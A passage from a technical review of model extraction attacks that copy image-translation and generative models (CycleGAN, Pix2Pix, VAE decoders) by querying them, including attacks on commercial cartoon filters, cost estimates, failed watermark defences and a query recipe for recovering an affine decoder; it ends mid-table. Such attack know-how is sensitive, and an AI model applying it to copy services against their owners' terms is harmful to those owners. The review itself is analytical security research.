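Pix2Pix is the simpler method for people who do have pairs. It comes from Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*. There is one generator and one discriminator, and the generator minimises

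adversarial loss + 100 × ‖y − G(x)‖₁

where y is now the correct output for the input x. The second term pulls every pixel toward the right answer. Used alone it gives blurry pictures, because the safest guess is an average of all the plausible outputs. The adversarial term penalises blur, which is easy to spot as fake. The discriminator sees the input and the output together, so a sharp picture that doesn't match the upload fails too.

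Training on paired images makes a large difference. Zhu and colleagues used Pix2Pix and CycleGAN to generate street photos from maps that label each pixel as road, car, tree and so on. They then ran a separate recognition network on the generated photos to recover the labels. It got 71% of pixels right with Pix2Pix and 52% with CycleGAN. When the two methods instead generated labels from photos, Pix2Pix got 85% of pixels right and CycleGAN got 58%. Zhu and colleagues treated Pix2Pix as an upper bound on what CycleGAN, their own method, could achieve.

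Once the owner has trained the Monet model, though, anyone who uploads a photo gets the matching "painting" back. The copier can collect thousands of these pairs, which already contain the scarce style, and train a Pix2Pix on them. The pairs may even be easier to learn from than natural ones. A real scene has many acceptable paintings, but a trained model gives essentially one answer for each photo, so the copy has fewer alternatives to average over.

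Paired training can also work with little data. Isola and colleagues generated decent images of building façades after training on 400 images, which took under two hours on a single graphics processor.

### The three targets

| | Monet style | Selfie to anime | Super-resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's design | CycleGAN | UGATIT | SRGAN |
| Target's training inputs | 6,287 photos | 3,400 selfies | 800 photos |
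| Copy's design | Pix2Pix | Pix2Pix | SRResNet |
| Images the copier sent | 14,034 | 162,770 | 2,650 |

UGATIT is related to CycleGAN and adds a module that picks out a picture's important features. SRGAN and SRResNet are closely related designs for enlarging photos.

The anime model is the one behind the public website selfie2anime.com. Szyller and colleagues didn't attack the live site, because its terms of service restrict reverse engineering and scraping. The site's developers had disclosed their data and architecture, so the researchers trained their own version and queried that. They call their targets "real-world" models, which is fair for the designs, but the attack wasn't tested against a real service's limits on use or any processing it might apply to the pictures it returns.

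In every task the copier used more photos than the owner had, and in the anime task it used 48 times as many. But photos are easy to get. The copier's selfies came from CelebA, the public collection of celebrity faces that Hu and Pang also used. The copier did not have to collect the 3,400 anime faces that were also in the owner's training set.

Of the three attacks, the super-resolution one is the least convincing example of theft. Anyone can make matched pairs for this task by shrinking large photos, which is how the target's own 800 pairs were made. The copier's 2,650 photos came from a public dataset that has full-size versions, so a copier could have trained on matched pairs from that dataset without querying the target.

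### How close the copies came

For the two style tasks, the researchers computed FID between each model's output and real examples of the style. This is roughly what "accuracy" means for a copied generator. They also computed it between the copy's output and the target's, which is fidelity. They did both on photos held out from the target's own dataset and on a separate benchmark that neither model had trained on. These are the values in the paper's first version, and lower is better:

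| Task | Test photos | Target to real style | Copy to real style | Copy to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 751, target's dataset | 58.05 | 61.62 | 42.86 |
| Monet | 4,319, benchmark | 49.59 | 53.99 | 15.38 |
| Anime | 100, target's dataset | 69.02 | 137.68 | 138.61 |
| Anime | 13,233, benchmark | 56.06 | 69.42 | 19.67 |

The Monet copy is only 6% to 9% further from real Monets than the target is. The anime copy does fairly well on the benchmark, where its score is 24% worse than the target's, but badly on the target's own test photos, where its score of 137.68 is twice the target's 69.02. The paper's February 2023 revision gives the copy's score as 108.68 instead, which is still poor compared with the target's.

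Some of this may come from the test set of only 100 pictures, because small samples inflate FID. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026), a variant of FID was 25% higher on 60 images than on 600, with the same generator and pool of medical images. The target's score of 69.02 comes from equally few photos, so it is inflated too. The inflation may differ between the two models, but it is unlikely to account for a doubling.

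A more likely cause is the kind of photo. The copier trained on celebrity portraits, and the benchmark (Labeled Faces in the Wild) also consists largely of photos of public figures, while the target's test set consists of selfies. A copy learns how the target changes the pictures the copier sent, and may make mistakes on other kinds. Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Model Extraction Attacks in GAN-Based Image Translation via Domain Shift Mitigation*, later designed an improved attack to address this weakness.

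Super-resolution allows a stricter test, because the original large photo is the correct answer. The researchers used two standard scores, and higher is better for both. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small windows in two pictures, and is 1 when they are identical. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures pixel error on a logarithmic scale:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / root-mean-square error)

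for pixel values from 0 to 255.

| Test photos | Score | Target to original | Copy to original | Copy to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, target's dataset | SSIM | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 200, target's dataset | PSNR | 24.67 | 23.24 | 24.74 |
| 294, benchmark | SSIM | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| 294, benchmark | PSNR | 22.59 | 18.13 | 20.64 |

On the target's own dataset, the copy does better than the target on one metric and slightly worse on the other. On the benchmark, it does clearly worse. A PSNR of 22.59 corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 19 out of 255, and a PSNR of 18.13 to about 32.

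Szyller and colleagues conclude that the two models perform similarly because the differences in the means fall within the standard deviations. This is the wrong comparison, because the standard deviations (9.51 and 6.73 for PSNR on the benchmark) measure how much the score varies from photo to photo, and the average over 294 photos is known far more precisely. Treating the two sets of scores as independent gives a standard error of about 0.7 for the difference, and the observed difference of 4.46 is more than six times that. The copy works, but it enlarges unfamiliar photos visibly less well than the original.

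### What 125 people thought

A photo has no single correct Monet-style version, and the researchers didn't trust FID to match human judgement, so they recruited 125 people as judges through social media, institutional channels and personal contacts. For each style task, participants saw 20 pairs, each with an original photo and its restyled version. The target had restyled ten of the photos and the copy the other ten. Participants scored each restyled image from 1 (no resemblance to a Monet of that scene, or to an anime version of that person) to 5 (very similar).

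| Task | Target's mean score | Copy's mean score | Difference | p-value, Welch's t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 3.20 | 2.91 | 0.29 | 0.000000018 |
| Anime | 3.11 | 3.08 | 0.03 | 0.63 |

Welch's t-test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. It divides the difference by its standard error, √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂), where v is the variance of each model's scores and n is the number of scores. It doesn't assume that the two variances are equal. For anime, chance would produce such a difference 63% of the time, so there is no sign that people preferred the target. For Monet, chance would produce it about twice in a hundred million tries, so people did like the target's pictures better.

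With 125 people and ten pictures, each model has 1,250 scores per task, enough to make even a small difference statistically significant. The researchers ran a second test to check whether the difference was small enough to ignore. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the procedure. One picks a bound, the smallest difference that would matter, and runs two one-sided tests. The first tests against a true difference at or above the bound, and the second against a true difference at or below minus the bound. If the data reject both possibilities, the models count as equivalent. The Monet difference passes this test even though it is also significantly different from zero.

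The researchers set the bound at 0.3 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. They convert this to about 0.49 points on the five-point scale for Monet. The Monet scores passed, and would have passed with a bound as narrow as 0.38 points. The anime scores would have passed with a bound as narrow as 0.11 points.

The Monet copy probably passes by a much smaller margin than it appears to. The paper lists standard deviations of 1.59 (target) and 1.76 (copy) for the Monet scores. Those would be very large for a scale from 1 to 5, where the maximum is 2, and they don't reproduce the paper's p-value. If they are variances, the standard error is √((1.59 + 1.76)/1,250) = 0.052, the difference is 5.6 standard errors, and the p-value comes out about right. The pooled standard deviation would then be 1.29, and a bound of d = 0.3 would correspond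 to 0.39 points, so the Monet copy would pass at 0.38.

With a bound of d = 0.2, it fails on either reading of the numbers. Lakens gives 0.2 as the usual benchmark for a small effect. The study had enough scores to test that bound, since by his table 429 per group give an 80% chance of confirming equivalence if there is no true difference. Researchers in other fields have chosen very different bounds. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* uses 0.10, which the Monet copy would fail and the anime copy would still pass, while *An item sorting heuristic to derive equivalent parallel test versions* uses 0.6. Lakens recommends fixing the bound in advance, ideally based on what difference would matter in practice. For an owner, that would be the difference at which customers stop switching to a cheaper rival, which nobody has measured.

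The study has other limitations. The calculation treats the 1,250 scores as independent, although each person gave ten of them to each model, and a generous rater gives higher scores throughout. Ten pictures per model is also a small sample, so one or two unrepresentative landscapes could account for a good part of the 0.29. Finally, both targets scored only a little above 3 out of 5, so people judged the copies to be about as good as targets they didn't find especially convincing.

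The Monet copy is closer to its target's performance by FID, but the anime copy is closer by human judgement. Szyller and colleagues take this mismatch as a sign that the field needs better automatic measures. It is at least a reason not to rely too heavily on the anime copy's bad FID score or the Monet copy's good one.

### Getting by with fewer queries

The copier's 162,770 selfies were simply the CelebA training set, so their number says little about how many a copy needs. For the revised paper, the researchers also trained copies on 25%, 50% and 75% of the data. Their cost estimate budgets for fewer queries than they had originally sent in both style tasks:

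| Task | Images originally sent | Queries in the cost estimate | Share | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anime | 162,770 | 80,000 | 49% | $1,250 |
| Monet | 14,034 | 10,000 | 71% | $160 |
| Super-resolution | 2,650 | 2,700 | all | $50 |

This suggests that they saw little benefit from the second half of the selfies or roughly the last quarter of the landscapes, while the super-resolution copy could use all of its set, which was by far the smallest. A query cap would have to be well below these levels to do much harm to a copy.

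The costs assume $0.016 per picture, OpenAI's price for a 256 × 256 image in January 2023. Mi and colleagues list commercial image translation services that charge up to $0.09 per picture, so $0.016 is not an upper bound, as Szyller and colleagues claim. They call it one because it bought the use of a much larger text-to-image model. At $0.09 per picture, the anime copy would cost $7,200, which is still not much for a business.

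A copier can also make extra training pairs without sending more queries, by flipping or rotating an upload and the returned picture together. The new pair is correct only if the target would have returned that altered picture for the altered upload. It probably would for a mirrored landscape, but probably not for an upside-down face, which a model trained on upright selfies may handle quite differently.

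Other common ways of varying training pictures can harm the copy. Cutout, which blanks out part of a picture, made the Monet copy slightly worse and the anime copy much worse. The researchers' explanation is that Monet's style is the same across the canvas, so a missing patch matters little, whereas an anime face depends on how its parts fit together.

### Defences borrowed from classifiers

Most defences against model extraction were designed for classifiers, and many don't apply here. Some alter the confidence values that a classifier returns, but an image translation model returns none. Others look for suspicious queries, such as synthetic images or inputs close to the boundary between two classes, but this copier sends ordinary photos, as honest customers do. Szyller and colleagues argue that such detectors wouldn't work, though they didn't test this. Their argument covers only the content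 of the queries, not their number, since few honest customers would have 80,000 selfies to convert.

The researchers tested watermarking, which doesn't prevent copying but lets an owner prove it afterwards. They adapted DAWN, a scheme some of them had developed for classifiers. DAWN deliberately gives wrong labels to a small fraction of each customer's queries and keeps a record of them. A copy trained on those answers learns the wrong labels, so the owner can later check a suspected copy for them. For image translation, the researchers altered 0.5% of the returned pictures by blurring them, removing the colour or adding text.

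None of the three alterations survived in the copy. Traces appeared in the first 5 to 10 passes through the training data, then faded. In the Monet task, only about 70 of the 14,034 pictures (0.5%) were altered. The copy was trained on the other 99.5% to do something else with similar photos, which may be why the alterations faded. Altering more pictures might work better, but honest customers would also get the blurred ones.

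As a defence, the researchers also tried hiding a fingerprint, a sequence of bits, in every returned picture. Earlier work had shown that a GAN trained on fingerprinted pictures reproduces the fingerprint in its own output. Here the fingerprinting itself failed. Either the network that adds the fingerprint broke down and produced random pixels, or the detector read the bits correctly only 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Running the original code and contacting its authors didn't solve the problem. The result is better read as a failed replication than as evidence that fingerprints can't pass from a target to its copy.

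The last idea was to poison the copier's training data with adversarial noise, small changes to a picture that are calculated to mislead a neural network. The owner can calculate such noise only against a model they have, so the researchers used the target's discriminator. They let each pixel change by up to 0.25, which is a quarter of the full range if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or an eighth if they run from −1 to 1. Customers might well notice either. The noise didn't mislead the copy's discriminator, and the copy trained normally.

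In a related test, noise that disrupted a CycleGAN did not disrupt a Pix2Pix. An owner could train several GANs of different designs and look for noise that disrupts all of them. Szyller and colleagues consider that too expensive, and a copier could still switch to another design.

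## Commercial cartoon filters copied with 2,000 images each

All the image generators described so far ran on the researchers' own computers. Mi and colleagues copied three paid services that were open to the public, sending only 2,000 pictures to each. Two are Imglarger filters that turn portraits into cartoons, one in 2D and the other in 3D. The third is a Baidu AI Cloud filter that turns landscape photos into cartoons. Mi and colleagues first tested their method in the laboratory, on targets whose training data they had.

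### Bad examples in the copier's training data

A copier usually can't get the target's training photos and has to upload public photos that seem close enough. In the laboratory, Mi and colleagues copied a CycleGAN that turns horses into zebras and had been trained mostly on photos of horses in the wild. The copier's 2,623 horse pictures came from a public collection of animal images and included sculptures and paintings. The target failed to turn some of these into zebras, and the failures went into the copy's training data as if they were correct outputs. Mi and colleagues call the mismatch between the two sets of images domain shift, and show similar failures from Imglarger's face filters.

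They argue that domain shift limits how much a copier can gain by sending more queries, but the figures in their supplement only partly support this. More queries don't remove the bad examples, but they still helped in two of three tasks when the baseline attack, by Szyller and colleagues, was rerun with about twice as many. On the Van Gogh task, which repaints landscape photos in his style, the copy's FID worsened from 112.31 to 120.55. On the horse task it improved from 115.09 to 86.88, and a copied super-resolution model also improved slightly.

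### Penalising errors in fine detail

The first of their two remedies comes from *Wavelet Knowledge Distillation* (2022), a paper on shrinking image translation GANs so that they run faster. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that GANs get the broad layout of a picture nearly right but do badly on fine detail such as edges and textures, and that small GANs do worst.

A wavelet transform separates the two. Mi and colleagues don't name the wavelet they used, but the simplest one, the Haar wavelet, works on blocks of four pixels. For a block with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, it computes

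- overall brightness: (a + b + c + d)/2
- left–right difference: (a − b + c − d)/2
- top–bottom difference: (a + b − c − d)/2
- diagonal difference: (a − b − c + d)/2

Suppose the target draws the edge of a zebra stripe, with both left pixels at 200 and both right pixels at 40. The brightness value is 240, the left–right difference is 160, and the other two values are zero. A blurry copy that makes all four pixels 120 has the same brightness value but a left–right difference of zero, so its whole error of 160 is in the detail. If the copy instead drew the stripe correctly but made every pixel 10 units too dark, its detail error would be zero.

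The copy's training loss becomes

L = L₀ + α · average of ‖H(copy(x)) − H(target(x))‖₁

where L₀ is the usual loss for the copy's design, x is an uploaded picture, and H keeps only the three difference values. Mi and colleagues apply the transform twice, the second time to the brightness values from the first, which picks up slightly coarser detail. They raise α gradually during training, to 0.15 for style tasks and 0.25 for super-resolution, to stop the new term from interfering with the rest of the loss.

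It isn't clear that the wavelet term deals with domain shift, since it rewards the copy for matching the detail in the target's output even when that output is a botched zebra. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that the term may just make copies sharper. Their small models trained on the same photos as the large models they imitated, so there was no domain shift, but the term still helped. It improved the FID of a horse-to-zebra CycleGAN a sixteenth of the original size from 85.04 to 77.04, whereas matching whole images pixel by pixel improved it only to 84.08.

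### Looking for flat minima

The second remedy changes how the copy's weights move during training. Ordinary training moves the weights w downhill on the loss L, in steps of

w ← w − η∇L(w)

where ∇L is the gradient and η sets the size of the step. The copier can compute this loss only for their own photos. For the kind of photo the target learned from, the loss surface is a little different, as if someone had shifted it sideways. If the copy's weights lie at the bottom of a narrow valley, a small shift leaves them partway up a steep wall. In a wide valley, the same shift makes little difference.

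Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for wide valleys by minimising the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. Each update has two steps:

1. Find the nearby point where the loss is highest, approximately, by moving uphill: ε = ρ · ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖.
2. Return to w and update it with the gradient from that nearby point: w ← w − η∇L(w + ε).

In a model with a single weight, ρ = 0.05 and η = 0.01, an ordinary step from w = 0.01 lands exactly on the bottom of a narrow valley where L = 50w². The sharpness-aware step uses the slope at 0.06, which is six times as steep, and lands at −0.05. The next step lands at 0.05, and the weight keeps jumping between these two values. In a wide valley where L = 0.5w², the first sharpness-aware step moves the weight only from 0.01 to 0.0094. A real model has millions of weights, which give it many ways out of a narrow valley, and it tends to end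 up in a wider one.

Mi and colleagues know of no earlier work that trained GANs this way. They apply the update separately to each generator and discriminator, with ρ = 0.05 for style tasks and 0.03 for super-resolution. Every update needs two gradient calculations, which roughly doubles the computation but takes no extra queries. They plot the loss around two horse-to-zebra copies, one trained with the sharpness-aware update and one without, and the sharpness-aware copy lies in a flatter region.

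### Laboratory results

The style targets were CycleGANs trained on public datasets, and the super-resolution target was the published model Real-ESRGAN. The copier had 2,623 horse pictures, 2,000 landscape photos and 2,000 frames from Japanese animated films. Mi and colleagues used Pix2Pix for the style copies and CycleGAN for the super-resolution copy. They measured accuracy by comparing the outputs with real zebra photos, real Van Gogh paintings or the original large pictures. Lower FIDs and higher PSNRs are better.

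| Task | Measure | Target | Baseline attack | Improved attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse to zebra | Accuracy (FID) | 63.08 | 115.09 | 82.63 |
| Horse to zebra | Fidelity (FID) | – | 75.65 | 57.87 |
| Photo to Van Gogh | Accuracy (FID) | 109.78 | 112.31 | 110.00 |
| Photo to Van Gogh | Fidelity (FID) | – | 59.83 | 59.09 |
| Super-resolution | Accuracy (PSNR) | 34.56 | 27.67 | 29.73 |
| Super-resolution | Fidelity (PSNR) | – | 27.89 | 29.73 |

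The improved attack does best on the horse task, where it closes 62% of the gap between the baseline copy and the target. In the printed examples, the baseline copy barely adds stripes to the horses. The improved copy still falls well short of the target (82.63 against 63.08). Zhang and colleagues' full-size CycleGAN scored 61.34 on the same task, close to this target's score, so the two papers' figures are probably roughly comparable. If so, the improved copy is about as good as their CycleGAN at a sixteenth of its size, which scored 85.04.

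On Van Gogh pictures, the baseline copy was already within three points of the target, which left little to improve. Mi and colleagues also report the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which compares the same Inception features as FID but isn't inflated by small samples. Multiplied by 100, it is 2.73 ± 0.43 for the target, 3.01 ± 0.41 for the baseline copy and 2.66 ± 0.37 for the improved copy. These ranges overlap, so the improved attack shows no clear advantage here.

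The improved copy does moderately better than the baseline copy at super-resolution. The PSNR values correspond to typical pixel errors of about 4.8 out of 255 for the target, 10.5 for the baseline copy and 8.3 for the improved copy. The 200 test pictures came from the same collection of animated films as the copier's training pictures, so this task doesn't test how the copy handles the target's kind of photo.

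Mi and colleagues also tried each remedy separately, on the horse task only:

| Wavelet term | Sharpness-aware training | Accuracy (FID) | Fidelity (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 115.09 | 75.65 |
| Yes | No | 100.69 | 68.01 |
| No | Yes | 104.04 | 70.72 |
| Yes | Yes | 82.63 | 57.87 |

Each remedy helps, and together they improve accuracy by 32.46 points, more than the 25.45-point sum of their separate gains. The difference of about 7 points could be chance, but the total gain is too large for that. Mi and colleagues report no repeated training runs. Zhang and colleagues trained each of their horse-to-zebra models eight times, and FID varied between runs by 2 to 10 points, depending on the model.

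The same caution applies to their claim that the improved attack with 2,000 to 3,000 queries beats the baseline with 4,000 to 5,000. The supplement gives the exact query counts as 2,623 against 5,372 for horses and 2,000 against 4,000 for the other two tasks. On horses, the improved attack scores better, at 82.63 against 86.88, but the difference is within the spread between training runs. On Van Gogh pictures, it scores better, at 110.00 against 120.55, only because the baseline got worse with more queries.

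For super-resolution, the improved copy has a PSNR of 29.73 in the main paper and 29.56 in the supplement. Both beat the baseline's 28.44 with 4,000 queries. The improved copy's LPIPS, a measure of visible difference for which lower is better, is also inconsistent, at 0.145 in the main paper and 0.087 in the supplement. The baseline with 4,000 queries scores 0.092, so which copy does better on LPIPS depends on which figure is right. Overall, the results suggest that better training can roughly replace a doubling of queries, but not that it clearly beats one.

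### The three commercial services

For the attacks on Imglarger, Mi and colleagues uploaded 2,000 portraits from FFHQ, a public set of faces collected from Flickr. For Baidu, they uploaded 2,000 landscape photos. They didn't know how either company had built its filters, and they don't mention hitting a usage limit. They offer the code for this part only to legitimate researchers, on request.

They measured fidelity on 200 further portraits and 150 further landscapes:

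| Filter | Baseline, FID | Improved, FID | Baseline, KID × 100 | Improved, KID × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imglarger, 2D face | 63.20 | 59.61 | 1.79 ± 0.27 | 1.36 ± 0.20 |
| Imglarger, 3D face | 60.89 | 51.67 | 1.43 ± 0.18 | 0.61 ± 0.13 |
| Baidu, landscape | 68.55 | 64.65 | 1.47 ± 0.21 | 1.21 ± 0.20 |

These FIDs don't show clearly how good the copies are. FID uses a covariance matrix for 2,048 features, and Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIND* that this matrix can't be estimated properly from fewer images than features. In their tests, FID needed more than 10,000 images to distinguish generated pictures from real ones reliably. A perfect copy would still score zero on 150 images, because the copy and the service process the same photos, but it's unclear how good an imperfect copy with a score of 50 or 60 is. The fidelity value of Szyller and colleagues' Monet copy was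 almost three times as high on one test set as on the other.

FID is more useful for comparing the two attacks. *M3-Score* (2026), which tested FID on medical images, found that it varied by only 3.6% between repeated draws of 100 images, and describes it as suitable for comparisons within one study at a fixed sample size. FID is still inflated by an amount that depends on the model, as Chong and Forsyth found, but KID avoids this problem. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, a variant of KID stayed the same when the samples shrank from 600 images to 50. Measured by KID, the improved attack is clearly better on 3D faces, but its advantage on the other two filters is about the size of the reported spread.

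The advantage on faces may also have a simpler cause than domain shift. Both face filters were copied with a CycleGAN, which doesn't normally use matched pairs, but the wavelet term does. If Mi and colleagues otherwise kept the standard loss, part of the gain may come just from using the pairs, and a plain Pix2Pix might have achieved that part too.

The researchers could have tested the copies more directly. They had the service's own cartoon of every test photo and could have compared it with the copy's version using PSNR or LPIPS, as they did for super-resolution. Two hundred pairs would have been plenty. They ran no user study, and they couldn't measure accuracy because the companies' training data is secret. The printed examples do look like the services' cartoons. The evidence shows that 2,000 queries are enough to make a working imitation of a commercial filter, but not whether customers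 would accept it as a replacement.

### The bill for a copy

Mi and colleagues list what such services charge per picture, though not what they themselves paid. At those prices, 2,000 pictures would cost:

| Service | Price per picture | 2,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu AI Cloud | $0.0064–$0.0614 | $13–$123 |
| VanceAI (not attacked) | $0.035 | $70 |
| Imglarger | $0.09 | $180 |

All three copies together would have cost between $373 and $483, plus the cost of computing. The 200 test portraits would add $18 for each Imglarger filter, but an attacker could skip most of the testing. Szyller and colleagues had budgeted 80,000 queries for their anime filter, 40 times the 2,000 used for each copy here, so a query cap that would have stopped their attack might not stop this one.

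Image translation is also an attractive target because it is expensive. Baidu charges at least 15 times as much for it as for image classification. Some vendors also sell their filters as encrypted software that runs on the customer's computer with no limit on use, so a copier pays only once and the vendor cannot count the queries.

### Copies from a single example, and pictures bought in bulk

Some image translation models can be copied without any queries. Spingarn and Michaeli (2024), in *Imitating the Functionality of Image-to-Image Models Using a Single Example*, took one before-and-after pair from a company's website or a published paper and trained a small network to reproduce it. They used this method to imitate several models, some of them commercial, that stain or label microscope images. The copies produced outputs almost indistinguishable from those of the originals.

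This works because many such models decide each pixel from a small area around it. If that area is 50 × 50 pixels, one 512 × 512 picture contains 214,369 overlapping examples. Spingarn and Michaeli had less success with targets trained against a discriminator. They copied two versions of a staining model, and the copy's PSNR against the target was 34.56 when the target was trained only on pixel errors and 28.56 when it was also trained adversarially. They suggest that adversarial training makes a model's output change more abruptly with its input, so a copier needs more examples. They did not test cartoon filters, but one example would probably not be enough to copy one, because a face cartoon depends on how the whole face fits together.

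Security researchers seem to have published no direct successor to Mi and colleagues' attack in 2025 or 2026. Recent work such as *RAPID* (2026), which proposes a defence, deals with text-to-image services. Other researchers have openly used commercial image editors to make training data, without describing this as an attack. For *ShareGPT-4o-Image*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025) collected 46,000 edited pictures and 45,000 generated from text, all from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and trained an open model on them in six hours on eight processors. The model, which couldn't edit pictures before, then scored 3.26 on an editing benchmark, slightly above open rivals trained on a million or more examples (3.17). The comparison doesn't include GPT-4o, so it doesn't show how much of GPT-4o's ability the open model acquired.

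Far fewer pictures can be enough for a narrower skill. In *OmniConsistency*, Song, Liu and Shou (2025) trained an add-on that helps an open image model keep people and objects intact when it changes a photo's style. They used 2,600 image pairs across 22 styles, or 80 to 150 per style, most or all of them made with GPT-4o. GPT-4o also judged how well the content was preserved, and gave the add-on 4.52 out of 5 and its own pictures 4.57.

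These projects discard bad examples. Song and colleagues had people check more than 5,000 pairs and kept about half. *Pico-Banana-400K* (Qian, Bocek-Rivele and colleagues, 2025) spent about $100,000 on roughly 400,000 examples of edits by a Google model and used a second Google model to judge them. The second model passed 93% of strong artistic restylings, 80% of photos turned into cartoons or sketches, and 65% of people turned into Pixar-like 3D characters. At a pass rate of 80%, getting 2,000 good cartoons would take about 2,500 queries, which would add $45 at Imglarger's price.

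## Variational autoencoders: what has been published and what a copier would need

Nobody seems to have published a query-based attack that copies a VAE image generator, the VAE decoder inside a text-to-image system, or a VAE that generates synthetic data tables. An obscure study may exist, since researchers use several names for such work, including extraction, stealing and distillation, but there are no VAE experiments comparable to those on GANs.

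*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), a survey of attacks on GANs and VAEs, lists model extraction among the attacks on VAE decoders. The only study it cites for this is the early version of Hu and Pang's, whose targets were all GANs. Sun and colleagues infer that the attack would work on a VAE decoder because, like a GAN's generator, it turns codes into images. The inference is reasonable, but no experiment supports it. They mark extraction of VAE encoders as unexplored. The other VAE attacks they describe have different aims, such as finding out whether a particular picture was in the training data.

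### VAEs that work for the attacker or the owner

VAEs have also been used to extract classifiers. In *An Extraction Attack on Image Recognition Model using VAE-kdtree Model*, Wen, Hu and Zheng (2021) chose queries with a VAE that the attacker already had. The VAE compresses a 28 × 28 picture of a digit or a piece of clothing into a code of two to four numbers. The attacker decodes a spread of codes into pictures, sends the pictures to the classifier and stores each code with the label that comes back. Further queries concentrate on codes near a border between two labels. To classify a new picture, the copy encodes it and looks up the labels of the nearest stored codes. With four numbers per code, the copies agreed with their targets on 89% to 90% of digits and 76% to 79% of clothing.

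Pal and colleagues instead built a VAE that lets a classifier's owner monitor incoming queries. Neither study addresses how hard a VAE is to copy.

### If the service returns only random images

No one has tested Hu and Pang's basic attack on a VAE, but it should work unchanged because it uses only the target's images. The copier could train a GAN on them without knowing that the target is a VAE.

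A simple VAE might be easier to copy than a GAN. Training on squared pixel error tends to produce soft, averaged pictures, which lack the fine detail that Zhang and colleagues found GANs have most trouble with. That lack of detail would also make such a VAE less worth copying.

The closest experiment comes from research on models trained on other models' output. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) trained a VAE on CelebA faces, then a second VAE only on the first one's pictures, a third only on the second's, and so on. With each round, error on real test photos rose quickly and the faces became worse and less varied, until the models produced essentially one face. When each new VAE also trained on the real photos and all the earlier output, the error rose much more slowly, but glasses and accessories still disappeared. This resembles the loss of rare features in Hu and Pang's copies.

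The second VAE in the first of these chains is in effect a copy of the first, made from random images. The researchers measured its error on real photos, not how far it was from the first VAE, so the experiment gives no fidelity value. Most of the damage came from repeating the process, and a copier needs only one round.

### If the user can choose the latent codes

Copying from matched pairs of codes and images is regression, which means fitting a function to known inputs and outputs. The simplest case can be solved exactly.

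Suppose the decoder is affine:

x = Wz + b

where z is a latent code of d numbers, x is the image as a list of pixel values, W is a matrix and b is a fixed image. The copier can recover it as follows:

1. Send a code of all zeros. The service returns b.
2. Send a code with 1 in the first place and zeros elsewhere. The service returns b plus the first column of W, and subtracting b leaves the column.
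3. Do the same for each of the other places in the code.

This takes d + 1 queries, or 513 for d = 512. To see it with small numbers, take a code of two numbers and an image of three pixels:

| Code sent | Image returned | What the copier learns |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (100, 50, 20) | b = (100, 50, 20) |
| (1, 0) | (130, 50, 10) | first column of W = (30, 0, −10) |
| (0, 1) | (100, 90, 25) | second column of W = (0, 40, 5) |

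The copier can now predict the image for any code. For the code (2, 1), the predicted image is (100 + 60, 50 + 40, 20 − 20 + 5) = (160, 90, 5).

Fewer than d + 1 queries can't be enough, because they leave at least one direction in the space of codes untried, and many different decoders would fit the answers. The copier doesn't need to use these particular d + 1 codes, since random codes almost always give solvable equations.

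Logistic regression also took d + 1 queries, but each query returned a single number, while each query here returns a whole image. With 64 × 64 colour images, 513 images determine about 6.3 million unknowns. That is about 1% of the 50,000 images in Hu and Pang's main experiments.

### Why a real decoder takes more

A real decoder is a deep non-linear network, so the effect of changing one number in the code depends on the starting code. Suppose a decoder draws a hat only when the first number exceeds 1.5. The queries above set that number to 0 and 1, so none of the returned images contains a hat, and the resulting copy never draws one.

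Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *FlowGuard*, write the general case as a Taylor expansion around a reference code z₀:

D(z) = D(z₀) + J(z − z₀) + r, with ‖r‖ ≤ (β/2) ‖z − z₀‖²

J is the matrix of slopes at z₀, and β limits how fast those slopes change. The first two terms form an affine decoder, which a copier could estimate from about d + 1 queries close to z₀. The remainder r is that decoder's error, and its bound quadruples when the distance from z₀ doubles. Two random codes of 512 numbers typically lie about 32 apart, so one affine map may approximate most of the pictures poorly.

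In principle, a copier could fit a separate map around each of many codes, using 513 queries for each. It would make more sense to train a neural network on all the pairs and use it to interpolate between them. No formula gives the number of queries this would take, because the number depends on the decoder and on how well the copy's design suits that decoder.

### Decoders inside latent diffusion models

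Experiments on this kind of regression exist, but they aim to make image generation more efficient. Latent diffusion models remove noise from a compressed code, and their last step, the VAE decoder, is slow and needs a lot of memory, so several groups have trained small replacements.

Yang and colleagues fitted affine maps from codes to images to get a quick preview of half-finished pictures, so that a filter could stop unsafe ones early. Maps fitted to only 100 pairs of codes and images produced recognisable pictures at 128 × 128 pixels, though they were blurrier than the originals and slightly off in colour. The final system used 2,000 examples per model.

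Yang and colleagues' 100 pairs were enough, presumably because their maps reuse the same few weights at every position in the picture, so that each pair supplies thousands of small examples. Spingarn and Michaeli's copies from a single picture worked for much the same reason. Yang and colleagues' maps have between 12 and 310,000 parameters, while a general affine map from a code for the first version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, to a 128 × 128 colour picture has about 805 million weights. The code has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, so the method above would take 16,385 queries. A copier who guesses that a decoder works locally could therefore save many queries.

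Buzovkin and Shilov (2025), in *Toward Lightweight and Fast Decoders for Diffusion Models*, trained non-linear replacements for a Stable Diffusion decoder on about 160,000 images. They tried two designs, a small autoencoder-style decoder and a compressed vision transformer, and compared the reconstructions with the original photos:

| Picture size | Decoder | PSNR (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
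|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | Original | 25.72 | 2.23 |
| 256 × 256 | Small autoencoder | 21.86 | 21.48 |
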